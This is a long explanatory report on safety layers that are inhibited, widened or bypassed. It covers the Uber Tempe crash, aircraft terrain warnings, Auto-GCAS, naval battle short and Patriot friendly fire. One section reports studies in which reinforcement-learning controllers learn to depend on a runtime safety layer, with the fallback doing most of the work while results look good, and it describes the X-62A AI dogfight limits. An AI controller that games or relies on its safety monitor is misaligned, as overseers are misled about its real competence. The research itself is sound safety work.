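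Uber's engineers had designed this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. For one second, the software could check the hazard and the driver could take over. When the delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting Herzberg. It only sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because the engineers had reserved hard braking for collisions that the car could avoid completely. It hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

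A rough calculation shows the effect of the delay. At 43 miles per hour, a car 1.2 seconds from a collision is about 23 metres away. If it brakes at once at 7 metres per second squared, it covers that distance in about 1.8 seconds and arrives at about 15 miles per hour. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the car would have arrived faster than this. Even so, the impact would have been slower and easier to survive, and Herzberg would have had slightly longer to get clear.

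Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own computer was driving, but for a different reason. Engineers expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

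In the terms used for Auto-GCAS, the one-second delay was threshold widening and the disabled Volvo system was an inhibit. Uber relied on the safety driver to compensate for both, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB identified her inattention as the probable cause. It criticised Uber for disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions, and named the company's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

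### Two F-16 crashes that do not belong in this group

When a fighter hits the ground, it may have lacked Auto-GCAS, the system may have failed, or someone may have switched it off. Only the last case is evidence about nuisance activations. The reports on two seemingly relevant F-16 crashes, both fatal and both after the system entered service, do not describe Auto-GCAS as switched off.

On April 4, 2018, a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, crashed while practising in Nevada. The Air Force's *Accident Investigation Board Report, F-16CM, T/N 91-0413* attributes the crash to the pilot losing consciousness under high g. He had flown upside down for 22 seconds, which lowered his tolerance to g, and then pulled more than 8.5 g in a descending half-loop. He made no deliberate control inputs for about five seconds and began to pull up again only about a second before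 impact.

When those inputs stopped, the aircraft was roughly 3,500 feet above the ground and losing more than 600 feet every second. Investigators put the lowest height for a safe recovery at 2,300 feet, so an automatic system would have had about two seconds to act.

This is the kind of crash Auto-GCAS exists to prevent, and F-16s had been getting the system since 2014, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that someone had switched it off. The investigators analyzed the flight recorder, controls, engine, hydraulics, electrics and ejection seat, but not ground-collision avoidance. So the crash can't be counted as a case of any of the three kinds.

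On the night of December 8, 2020, an F-16 pilot from the Wisconsin Air National Guard became disoriented in cloud and crashed into a forest in Michigan. The aircraft did not have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, although some F-16s of the same version did, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Accident Investigation Board Report, F-16C, T/N 86-0317*.

The F-16 lacked the automatic system, but it had an older function that warns the pilot when the aircraft gets down to the height it would lose in a 4 g pull-up, plus a buffer. That function relies on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft. The F-16 had rolled to as much as 135 degrees and was diving almost vertically, so the altimeter could not track the ground. The pilot would have had no warning from the function, even though nobody had switched it off.

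### Why the changes lasted

In the four civil cases, different people made the changes, but none of the changes had an expiry date.

| Accident | Who made the change | How long it lasted | How the NTSB treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | The FAA, at the local control centre's request | 30 months | Contributing factor |
| Ketchikan | Pilots, as a habit | The accident flight, and other flights before it | Safety issue, outside the probable cause |
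| Togiak | Pilots, with the company's permission | Probably most or all of the accident flight, as part of a routine | Contributing factor |
| Tempe | Uber's engineers | Whenever the computer was driving, until after the crash | Criticised; inadequate risk assessment was a contributing factor |

Guam is the only one of the four accidents in which officials are on record as calling the change temporary. They were waiting for a better terrain map, which was due in April 1995 but slipped to August. The new software that arrived the following year still contained the inhibit. By then the controllers were no longer getting the alarms that had prompted the change, so they had no complaints that might have led anyone to revisit it.

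After the accident, the FAA reviewed ten control towers and surveyed 105 air traffic staff and 33 technicians. The air traffic staff gave different answers about who had the authority to change the warning settings, and most remembered only an overview of the system from their initial training. The review also found incorrect altitude settings at three facilities. At two of them, the system would not have given an alert until an aircraft was hundreds of feet lower than intended.

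In the Alaskan aircraft, a Hageland pilot who meant to inhibit the alerts briefly could leave them off for the rest of the flight, because they stayed off until someone pressed the switch again. The NTSB cited research showing that pilots forget such delayed tasks when they are busy or interrupted, or when nothing reminds them. A cockpit lamp came on when the alerts were off, but if pilots inhibit the alerts on most flights, the lamp is lit on most flights and they have little reason to notice it. The NTSB later recommended a design in which alerts cannot stay inhibited indefinitely.

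An inhibited safety layer is easier to manage if it is disclosed rather than forgotten, because a crew that knows a protection is missing can at least take more care. When the FAA checked its 192 working low-altitude warning systems after the Guam crash, it disclosed that another, at Aspen in Colorado, was out of service because of the number of false alerts in the mountains. The agency had told pilots about the Aspen outage. The 1995 inspection report for Guam mentioned a similar notice, but investigators could not find one, and the Korean Air crew had no reason to think that the protection was missing.

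### What accident files leave out

Investigators examined only flights that crashed, so these cases may make inhibiting a warning look more dangerous than it is. The Promech pilots who told investigators they had inhibited alerts had all landed safely.

Researchers need to know how often pilots inhibit terrain warnings on ordinary flights to find out whether doing so raises the risk of a crash. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* reports that pilots at Promech and other Alaskan operators were inhibiting theirs most of the time. If they did so on 80 percent of flights and it made no difference to safety, about 80 percent of crashes would happen with the warnings inhibited.

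If *p* is the share of crashes with the system inhibited and *q* is the share of all flights with it inhibited, the risk on an inhibited flight relative to other flights is:

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

If *q* is 80 percent, the relative risk is 1 when 80 percent of crashes involve an inhibited system, and nearly 5 when 95 percent do. A handful of accidents can't establish that share precisely enough to show whether inhibiting the system is harmless or multiplies the risk almost fivefold.

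Aviation Week describes three Alaskan crashes in 2015 and 2016 (Ketchikan, Togiak and Juneau) in which the warnings were inhibited. If warnings were inhibited on 80 percent of all flights and the practice were harmless, three randomly chosen crashes would all involve inhibited warnings about 51 percent of the time. If the practice instead multiplied the risk of a crash by ten, the figure would be about 93 percent, which is less than twice as high. The evidence is weaker still because the article chose these crashes for their inhibited warnings.

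Even a good count of ordinary flights would not show how much danger inhibiting terrain warnings adds. Pilots inhibit the warnings when they fly low, often to stay beneath cloud, and flying low under cloud is dangerous even with the warnings on. In a simple comparison, some of the danger from weather and terrain would be wrongly attributed to inhibiting the warnings. Researchers would have to compare flights at similar heights, over similar ground and in similar conditions.

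Simulations avoid part of this problem because they test what the system would have done in the accident itself. The 64 seconds at Guam and Volvo's 20 runs are therefore much stronger evidence than the number of crashes with a system inhibited. They support the claim that a working system would have given the people in those two accidents a better chance of surviving.

But a simulation of a fatal accident can't show how much trouble the system would have caused on other days. After the FAA restored the Guam system, with settings meant to reduce false alerts, controllers still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the 30-month inhibit spared them about 16,000 alarms, and the warning before the fatal accident would have been hard to pick out among them. Volvo's simulations likewise don't show how often its emergency braking would have conflicted with Uber's computer in ordinary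 traffic.

Routine flight data could supply the missing comparison. Hageland had no programme for collecting such data when its aircraft crashed near Togiak, but it has since begun fitting monitoring equipment to its fleet. If that equipment records the position of the inhibit switch and the aircraft's height, analysts could match the records with weather reports and compare how often aircraft came dangerously close to the ground with the system inhibited and with it active. Near misses are more common than crashes, so analysts could gather enough cases without waiting for more fatal accidents.

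## What an intervention costs in performance, and when switching off is a reasonable choice

The Alaskan pilots who inhibited their terrain warnings mainly gained a quieter cockpit. A fighter pilot attacking a defended target could gain more by switching off the safety layer, because an unwanted fly-up may spoil the attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Switching it off could sometimes lower the pilot's total risk, but probably less often than the pilot's own experience suggests.

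### What the pilot loses

An early limit restricts a pilot even if the layer never trips, because a pilot who knows where the limit is will stay above it. In the 30-degree dive at 490 knots described earlier, a margin of 1.5 seconds made another 190 metres of height unusable. A pilot might want to use that height to fire from closer range or to stay hidden behind a ridge.

An intervention during the attack is more disruptive. In the same dive, a 5 g pull takes about 3.3 seconds to level the aircraft. The aircraft covers about 800 metres in that time, and its gun no longer points at the target. The pilot then has to give up the attack or come round again over defenders who now know the aircraft is there.

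An enemy gunner may also be able to predict the recovery, since every fly-up follows the same pattern. This matters little if the pilot was about to pull out the same way, but more if the pilot had planned to turn hard while climbing away to spoil the gunner's aim.

The interruption also takes up the pilot's attention. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, has experienced automatic trips in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the school uses to test experimental controllers. He told The Air Current that a pilot almost has to "take a breath for a second", because the aircraft still seems to be in trouble before it slowly recovers.

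Pilots can cancel a fly-up, but a mistaken cancellation is dangerous near the ground. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Skoog on tests in which a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. The test team had at first let pilots override the system at any time, and it learned from these flights how much protection that removed.

### Fly-ups in strafing passes

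Strafing drew the most pilot complaints about Auto-GCAS. The former test-squadron pilot who counted three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 hours told Jaros (2016, *In the Seat With AGCAS*) that a pilot who flies the pass at the planned speed and angle won't get a fly-up. A pilot who is slow and shallow will, he said, because a slow aircraft can't pull as many g and a shallow dive leaves it closer to the ground when it stops firing. A pilot who is steep and faster than about 500 knots will also get one.

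The earlier formula for height lost in a 5 g pull shows why speed matters. Suppose a pilot in a 30-degree dive stops firing 1,200 feet above the ground. At 450 knots the pull needs about 590 feet, which leaves 1.6 seconds to spare, just outside the 1.5-second nuisance budget. At 550 knots the pull needs about 880 feet and the aircraft descends faster, so the pilot has only 0.7 seconds to spare, well inside the budget.

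By this account, many of the strafing fly-ups were responses to passes that had become more dangerous than planned. A pilot who still intended to pull out in time could fairly call them nuisances, but they are weak evidence that the system was faulty. Jaros also describes a fatal crash in Utah in June 2009, before the F-16 had Auto-GCAS. Captain George Houghton was strafing at night with night-vision goggles, at more than 450 knots, and did not pull up in time. A pilot who switches the system off for strafing loses its protection on passes like Houghton's.

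The figure of three in 1,000 hours is one pilot's recollection of one test squadron, and he strongly supported the system. The Air Force publishes the number of saves, and the surveys by Lyons counted pilots who had experienced an activation. Neither source gives the number of nuisance fly-ups per flight hour or per strafing pass. The Air Force could calculate both from the data that Auto-GCAS records.

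### Comparing the risks of on and off

A pilot deciding whether to switch off needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance of hitting the ground on a sortie without the layer
- *s*, the share of those crashes that the layer would prevent
- *f*, the average number of nuisance fly-ups per sortie
- *c*, the chance that a nuisance fly-up leads to the loss of the aircraft

Switching off adds a risk of *p* × *s* and removes a risk of *f* × *c*, so it makes the pilot safer only if *f* × *c* is larger.

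Of the four, *s* is the most certain. *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) predicted that Auto-GCAS would eliminate 90 percent of the F-16's ground collisions, while the laboratory's figure is 98 percent of the deaths. The choice between them changes the result by less than a tenth. The hazard is less certain, since AFRL has attributed roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, about twice Weber's 26 percent.

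The following example uses invented values for *p* and *c*. It takes *s* as 90 percent and *f* as three nuisance fly-ups per 1,000 hours, with two-hour sorties. Results are per 100,000 sorties.

| | Training | Combat, same ground risk | Combat, ten times the ground risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collisions without the layer | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Aircraft the layer saves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Nuisance fly-ups | 600 | 600 | 600 |
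| Chance that one leads to a loss | Near zero | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Aircraft lost through nuisance fly-ups | Near zero | 3 | 3 |
| Safer setting | On | Off | On |

The middle column gives the case for switching off. Enemy fire makes each nuisance fly-up dangerous, while the risk of hitting the ground is the same as in training.

But the ground risk probably doesn't stay the same. AFRL lists the causes of these crashes as loss of consciousness under high g, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload. A pilot who is dodging missiles at night is probably more prone to most of them. In this example, combat has to make a ground collision only 3.3 times as likely for the two settings to be equally safe. Above that, the pilot is safer with the layer on, even though the nuisance fly-ups are as dangerous as before.

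The result also depends on the nuisance rate, which three events are too few to estimate precisely. In the middle column, a rate of one nuisance fly-up in 1,600 hours would lose about 0.6 aircraft per 100,000 sorties, and one in 110 hours would lose about 9. Since the layer saves 0.9, leaving it on is the better choice at the lower rate, but switching it off is better at the higher one. Pilots can't tell which rate is right from their own flying, because most have experienced no more than a few activations.

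A pilot may also have a better option than the normal mode or switching off. If the "min" mode, which has smaller safety buffers, prevented 70 percent of ground collisions and 90 percent of the nuisance fly-ups, then in the middle column it would save 0.7 aircraft and lose 0.3, a better result than either alternative. Those percentages are invented too, but they show why a pilot with a good reason to reject the normal mode may still have no good reason to switch off.

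The calculation was less favourable to the F-16's earlier warning systems. There were six, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and they had not changed the accident rate. If *s* was close to zero, a pilot gave up very little by switching one off, although *s* was low partly because pilots were already ignoring the warnings.

### Why experience favours switching off

A pilot who switches off a safety layer notices the benefit on the same sortie, because the interruptions stop, but sees the cost only in a crash. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described the same problem among American drivers in the 1970s in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. Each safe trip rewarded drivers for leaving the belt off, because they had saved some effort and lost nothing. The researchers estimated that about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, but that the chance of one over 40,000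 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, was about 1 percent.

Seventy-nine people, mostly students, received either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who received the lifetime figures, 39 percent expected to wear seat belts more. In the single-trip group, about 10 percent thought the information would change their use. The experiment measured only intentions. Each set of figures also came with a statement arguing for or against seat belts, so the figures alone may have had a smaller effect.

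In the invented example, too, a risk of 1 in 100,000 on each sortie becomes about 2 percent over a career of 2,000 sorties. A commander responsible for 100,000 sorties would expect to lose one aircraft. A pilot considering tonight's flight and a commander considering the whole force can both be right about the risk and still disagree about whether to switch the system off.

People also tend to choose what usually works, even when they know the odds. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) had groups of four play a repeated game. A "reckless" choice earned 1 point 98 percent of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.22 points. A "responsible" choice earned nothing, but it also carried a 2 percent chance of losing 60 points if anyone else in the group was reckless. The players saw these payoffs in advance, without the labels,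 and made the reckless choice 91 percent of the time.

Neglect of rare losses doesn't fully explain that result. Once one player is reckless, the responsible choice loses 1.2 points on average, so it makes sense for the others to be reckless too. A second version of the game gives clearer evidence of the neglect. The researchers added an option that usually earned 2 points but was always worse on average than the responsible choice. Players chose it 62 percent of the time, and the share of reckless choices fell to 16 percent.

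The game also shows how one person's choice can put others at risk, which the pilot's calculation leaves out. A crash can kill a second crew member or people on the ground. Nearby soldiers can also die if a strafing pass they were depending on is aborted. The risk to others is most direct with systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. AFRL has tested a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions, in which aircraft exchange their positions and speeds over a data link. A pilot who switched it off could also weaken the other pilot's protection.

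### Controllers that learn with a safety layer

When an AI system flies the aircraft, engineers can penalize interventions during its training. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and gradually learns which ones score well. A safety layer can prevent crashes during training, but the controller may then learn to depend on it.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. Some trained without a safety layer, and some of these lost points for breaking a safety limit. Others trained with a layer, with or without a penalty each time it intervened. The researchers tested the finished controllers with the layer on and off, and called a controller dependent if its performance dropped significantly without the layer.

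The table shows the share of successful dockings for one learning algorithm and one type of layer. Like Auto-GCAS, this layer predicts the path the fallback would follow and takes over at the last moment.

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the layer on | Success with the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
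| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made dependence on the layer less likely but didn't always prevent it. Controllers trained the same way also differed depending on the random numbers used to start training, so Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with a layer always carries some risk of dependence. Testing one finished controller with the layer switched off is therefore weak evidence of how the next one will perform without it.

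Success rates can also hide a controller's dependence on the safety layer. With a different layer, which used limits calculated in advance, controllers trained without a penalty docked successfully 85 percent of the time with the layer on and 83 percent with it off. But the layer had been intervening on about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the controllers broke a safety limit about 155 times per run. Controllers trained with the penalty broke a limit only about once per run and succeeded slightly more often. They also needed fewer interventions, but their runs averaged 710 steps, about twice as long.

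Training with this algorithm failed badly when the researchers recorded the layer's corrections in the training data as if the controller had chosen those actions itself. In the two-dimensional docking task with the second layer, none of these controllers docked successfully, whether the layer was on or off. The most reliable method overall was to train without a layer and penalise the controller for breaking limits. That requires letting the controller crash repeatedly, so it is practical only in simulation.

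*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a larger benefit from the layer. Its controllers learned what command to give and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers removed the layer and the penalty for triggering it, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a four-rotor drone. The drone also strayed further from its target state. Because they removed both together, the comparison doesn't show whether the layer or the penalty had helped.

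In another variant, the researchers fixed the waiting time and let the pendulum controller learn only its commands. The layer then intervened on 80.6 percent of steps. Someone watching the pendulum stay upright could have credited the learned controller with a result that came mostly from the fallback.

Engineers can also add the safety layer after training. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62A in which a layer supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the layer until the aircraft stayed within its limits. A controller trained without the layer can't learn to rely on it, but its training also doesn't discourage actions that trigger the layer.

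### Safety limits in the X-62A dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned controllers into the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023, one of these controllers flew a dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16, with two safety pilots aboard the X-62A, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

The aircraft already had a safety layer that engineers had proven in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that this layer monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the layer disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The test team left the layer unchanged for the AI. Gray said that the controllers were "completely unproven", and that the automatic disconnections allowed the team to rate every test as low risk.

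Shield AI was one of the companies that supplied the controllers for the dogfights. Its *Autonomy for the World* lists conditions for breaking off an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The company aimed for "near-zero" safety violations. It also expected the AI to win more than 90 percent of the engagements it began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive.

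*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. DARPA said the AI had not violated any training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. But an automatic trip disconnects the AI without the pilot touching the switch, and neither statement gives the number of trips. Officials also withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds. Without those two figures, outsiders can't work out how much the limits reduced the AI's combat performance.

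The tests also avoided the conditions in which a safety layer is most likely to be a nuisance. The aircraft stayed at least 10,000 feet up, and in the closest passes Kohler reports they were 2,000 feet apart, twice the minimum separation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A flights did not include contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air combat. It also notes a lack of real-world sensors, but DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force has flown 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in tests using live infrared data.

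Limits did not always make the AI a worse fighter. Early in the flights, pilots found it too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. Engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety both improved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations, in which the AI consistently beat human pilots, had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the live flights. Some of the AI's advantage in simulation may therefore have come from manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft.

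### Who feels the nuisance when no pilot is aboard

The Air Force planned to use lessons from these tests in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The pressure to loosen the layer has to come from people, because an AI controller doesn't get annoyed by a trip. Test engineers lose a test run when the layer disconnects the AI, and one aim of the g-limiting flights by Singletary and colleagues was to avoid such trips. A commander may lose an aircraft from the formation during an attack, and a pilot flying alongside has to react when the wingman suddenly breaks away.

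Unlike a pilot with an off switch, these people can retrain the controller to stay clear of the limit, as Shield AI did with closing speed, or widen the limit for every aircraft that runs the same software. Retraining takes longer but leaves the margin intact. Widening the limit improves the performance figures immediately, but a mistake affects the whole fleet.

The risk comparison also changes for an uncrewed aircraft. It has no pilot who could pass out and crash, although faulty sensors or an unfamiliar situation could still make the AI fly into the ground. With no pilot to lose, a commander has more reason to accept a crash to complete the mission. That reasoning is sounder for a limit that protects only the uncrewed aircraft than for one that keeps it away from other people. A commander who accepts the loss of a drone can reasonably lower its minimum altitude over empty desert, but reducing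 its separation from a crewed fighter puts that fighter's pilot at risk.

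## How wartime urgency loosens or removes safety layers

War gives commanders stronger reasons to accept risk, because a safeguard that interrupts an attack or shuts down a radar can get people killed. Sometimes they follow a procedure that lets a named person loosen or bypass a safeguard for a stated reason. People also informally work around safeguards that slow them down, and this gradual weakening may leave no decision for anyone to examine. An authorised bypass can still be a mistake, but engineers can study its dangers beforehand and investigators can find out who approved it.

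Armed forces publish little about how they configure flight-safety layers such as Auto-GCAS in combat. Most of the public evidence concerns interlocks that protect equipment, identification checks in air defence, and reviews of new weapons. Only the interlocks work like a runtime safety layer, but the same pressure to act quickly affects all three.

### Battle short

The US Navy builds a wartime override, called battle short, into some of its equipment. It bypasses interlocks, devices that shut equipment down or block an action when conditions are unsafe. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for sailors who maintain shipboard computers, describes a switch that bypasses the overheating interlocks, so the computer keeps running even when a failed part or poor cooling has made it too hot. According to the text, crews usually need this only in battle.

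In such a computer, the temperature sensor is the monitor and cutting the power is the fallback, so battle short is an inhibit. Battle short makes sense because cutting the power is safe only in peacetime. Suppose an overheating computer has a 20 percent chance of burning out in the next hour, and the ship can't aim its missiles without it. The captain gains nothing by taking that chance in harbour, but during a missile attack, shutting down to protect the computer may lose the ship.

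The case for switching off Auto-GCAS is weaker, because a fighter that flies into the ground is also lost to the mission. Switching it off lowers total risk only under the conditions given in the earlier risk comparison.

Because designers install the battle short switch, they can decide which interlocks it bypasses and analyse the hazards before anyone uses it. Bypassing an overheating interlock may only destroy a computer, but bypassing one on a high-voltage cabinet could electrocute a technician. With that analysis, a commander who authorises battle short can know which danger the crew is accepting. A sailor who jams an interlock by hand also keeps the power on, but without the analysis and perhaps without the commander's knowledge.

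Some of the computers also have a horn that warns of overheating. If the horn still works in battle short, the crew loses the automatic shutdown but keeps the warning, and can turn the computer off when the fighting stops.

### Weapons control status

Air-defence commanders can change how much identification a crew needs before it fires. US forces and their allies call this setting the weapons control status.

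| Status | When a crew may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | At any target it has not positively identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets it has positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order |

The statuses differ most for unidentified aircraft. Under weapons free, the crew may shoot one down, but under weapons tight it must wait for evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Moving from tight to free resembles threshold widening, because the crew accepts a greater risk of hitting a friendly aircraft to reduce the risk of letting an enemy one through.

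A change in weapons control status is easier to reverse than most of the changes in the civil accidents. A commander can tighten the status by radio when friendly aircraft are due to return. But even weapons hold allows a crew to fire in self-defence, so it gives little protection to a friendly aircraft that the crew mistakes for an incoming missile.

### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

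That mistake killed two British airmen in 2003. Patriot is a US ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its designers built it to defend against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion on improving its ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

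During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units had orders to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

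In the same campaign, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide what to do, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

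US Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) transponder, which should have answered a coded radio challenge to show that the aircraft was friendly. It also found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also focused more on recognising general threats than on false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had poor access to the wider picture of the air war. The board concluded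 that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The identification check had failed without the Tornado's crew knowing, and the self-defence rule let the battery fire on the remaining evidence. Nobody had switched off a safeguard, and a tighter weapons control status would not have stopped the battery from firing.

On April 2, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, the unit was keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution, so they couldn't fire immediately. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon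 as the launchers were ready.

Keeping the launchers on standby prevented firing, but the software could still decide to fire. The officer treated readying the launchers and firing them as separate steps, but in automatic mode the first led directly to the second. A precaution like this can make people feel they still control a decision they have only postponed.

In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

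### Why the automatic settings suited a different war

The Defense Science Board cautioned that the incidents had complex causes and that the data were often too poor to establish them exactly. It identified three shortfalls. The secure IFF system performed very poorly. Patriot batteries shared too little information with other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

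The automatic mode was meant for heavy missile attacks, when a crew may not have time to examine every target, so the Army trained operators to trust the software. But in the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

A simplified calculation shows why that ratio matters. Suppose a missile that gets through kills ten people on average, and shooting down a friendly aircraft kills two. A crew that wants to minimise deaths should fire when the odds that the target is a missile are better than 1 to 5. Before any radar evidence, the odds in Iraq were about 1 to 4,600. The evidence would have to be about 900 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft for firing to be the better choice.

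In a heavy attack with one missile for every five friendly aircraft, the starting odds would already be 1 to 5, and any evidence that pointed towards a missile would justify firing. The same software and the same radar track can therefore call for different decisions in different wars. The death tolls in this example are invented, and a real ballistic missile usually looks very different from an aircraft. Even so, the crew needs much stronger evidence when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

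Patriot units also had many opportunities for error. If all 60 or so units had observed all 41,000 flights, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one wrongful engagement per million would have produced two or three wrongful engagements. The true number of observations was smaller because no battery could see every flight, but the board also put it in the millions. A test programme would need millions of trials to measure an error rate that low.

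### The tightening that followed

Soon after the losses, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that if the system couldn't distinguish a missile from an aircraft, its crews needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. He pointed out that coalition forces controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there was American or British.

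The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion, although it considered the missile defence a success. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the IFF system and for safe return corridors, routes where crews expect friendly aircraft.

These recommendations are evidence that war can also lead to tighter safeguards, but they would not all have prevented the same accident. A human crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so adding another human decision would have changed little without more time or better information. Requiring a separate order to fire might have been enough to prevent the Hornet accident.

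The board also expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. More operator control would then use up seconds needed to respond, so an air force that tightens its settings after friendly fire may have to loosen them in the next war.

### The USS Gettysburg's identification failures

The US Navy had a similar failure more than 20 years later. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet, which narrowly escaped. The ship was helping to defend the carrier group against missiles and drones launched by the Houthis in Yemen.

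The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the ship. The investigators described problems with the equipment that identifies and tracks friendly aircraft, and poor coordination within the ship and the carrier group.

Like an inhibit, a degraded identification system leaves the crew with less protection than the procedures assume, although no one has chosen to switch it off. An inhibit requires an action that someone can record, while equipment can deteriorate over weeks as crews learn to work around its faults. By the time they need to make a fast decision, they may not know which indications to trust.

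When equipment failure makes identification less reliable, a commander could require more evidence before firing. That is hard when the crew expects an attack, because an unidentified object may be a missile seconds from the ship. Faced with both unreliable identification and a possible attack, the crews in these two cases fired.

### The urgent-need waiver for autonomous weapons

The US military also has safeguards that apply before a weapon reaches a combat unit. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve many of these weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before they enter service.

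The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement over the use of force and minimises the probability and consequences of failures. In cases of "urgent military need", any of them may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review.

The waiver covers the senior review but not the directive's testing requirements, which call for realistic tests of every autonomous weapon and further tests after later changes to check that those changes have not degraded critical safety features. If engineers widened a safety threshold in a weapon's software, they would have to test the change even if the Deputy Secretary had waived the review. Commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval.

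But in the senior review, officials verify that the testing took place under realistic conditions. A waiver removes one of the main checks on whether the duty to test has been met, though the duty itself still applies.

The directive also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery protecting an airfield from missiles would probably be exempt. The exemption makes sense for systems that have to react in seconds, but it means that a type of weapon with a record of fatal identification errors may never need the review.

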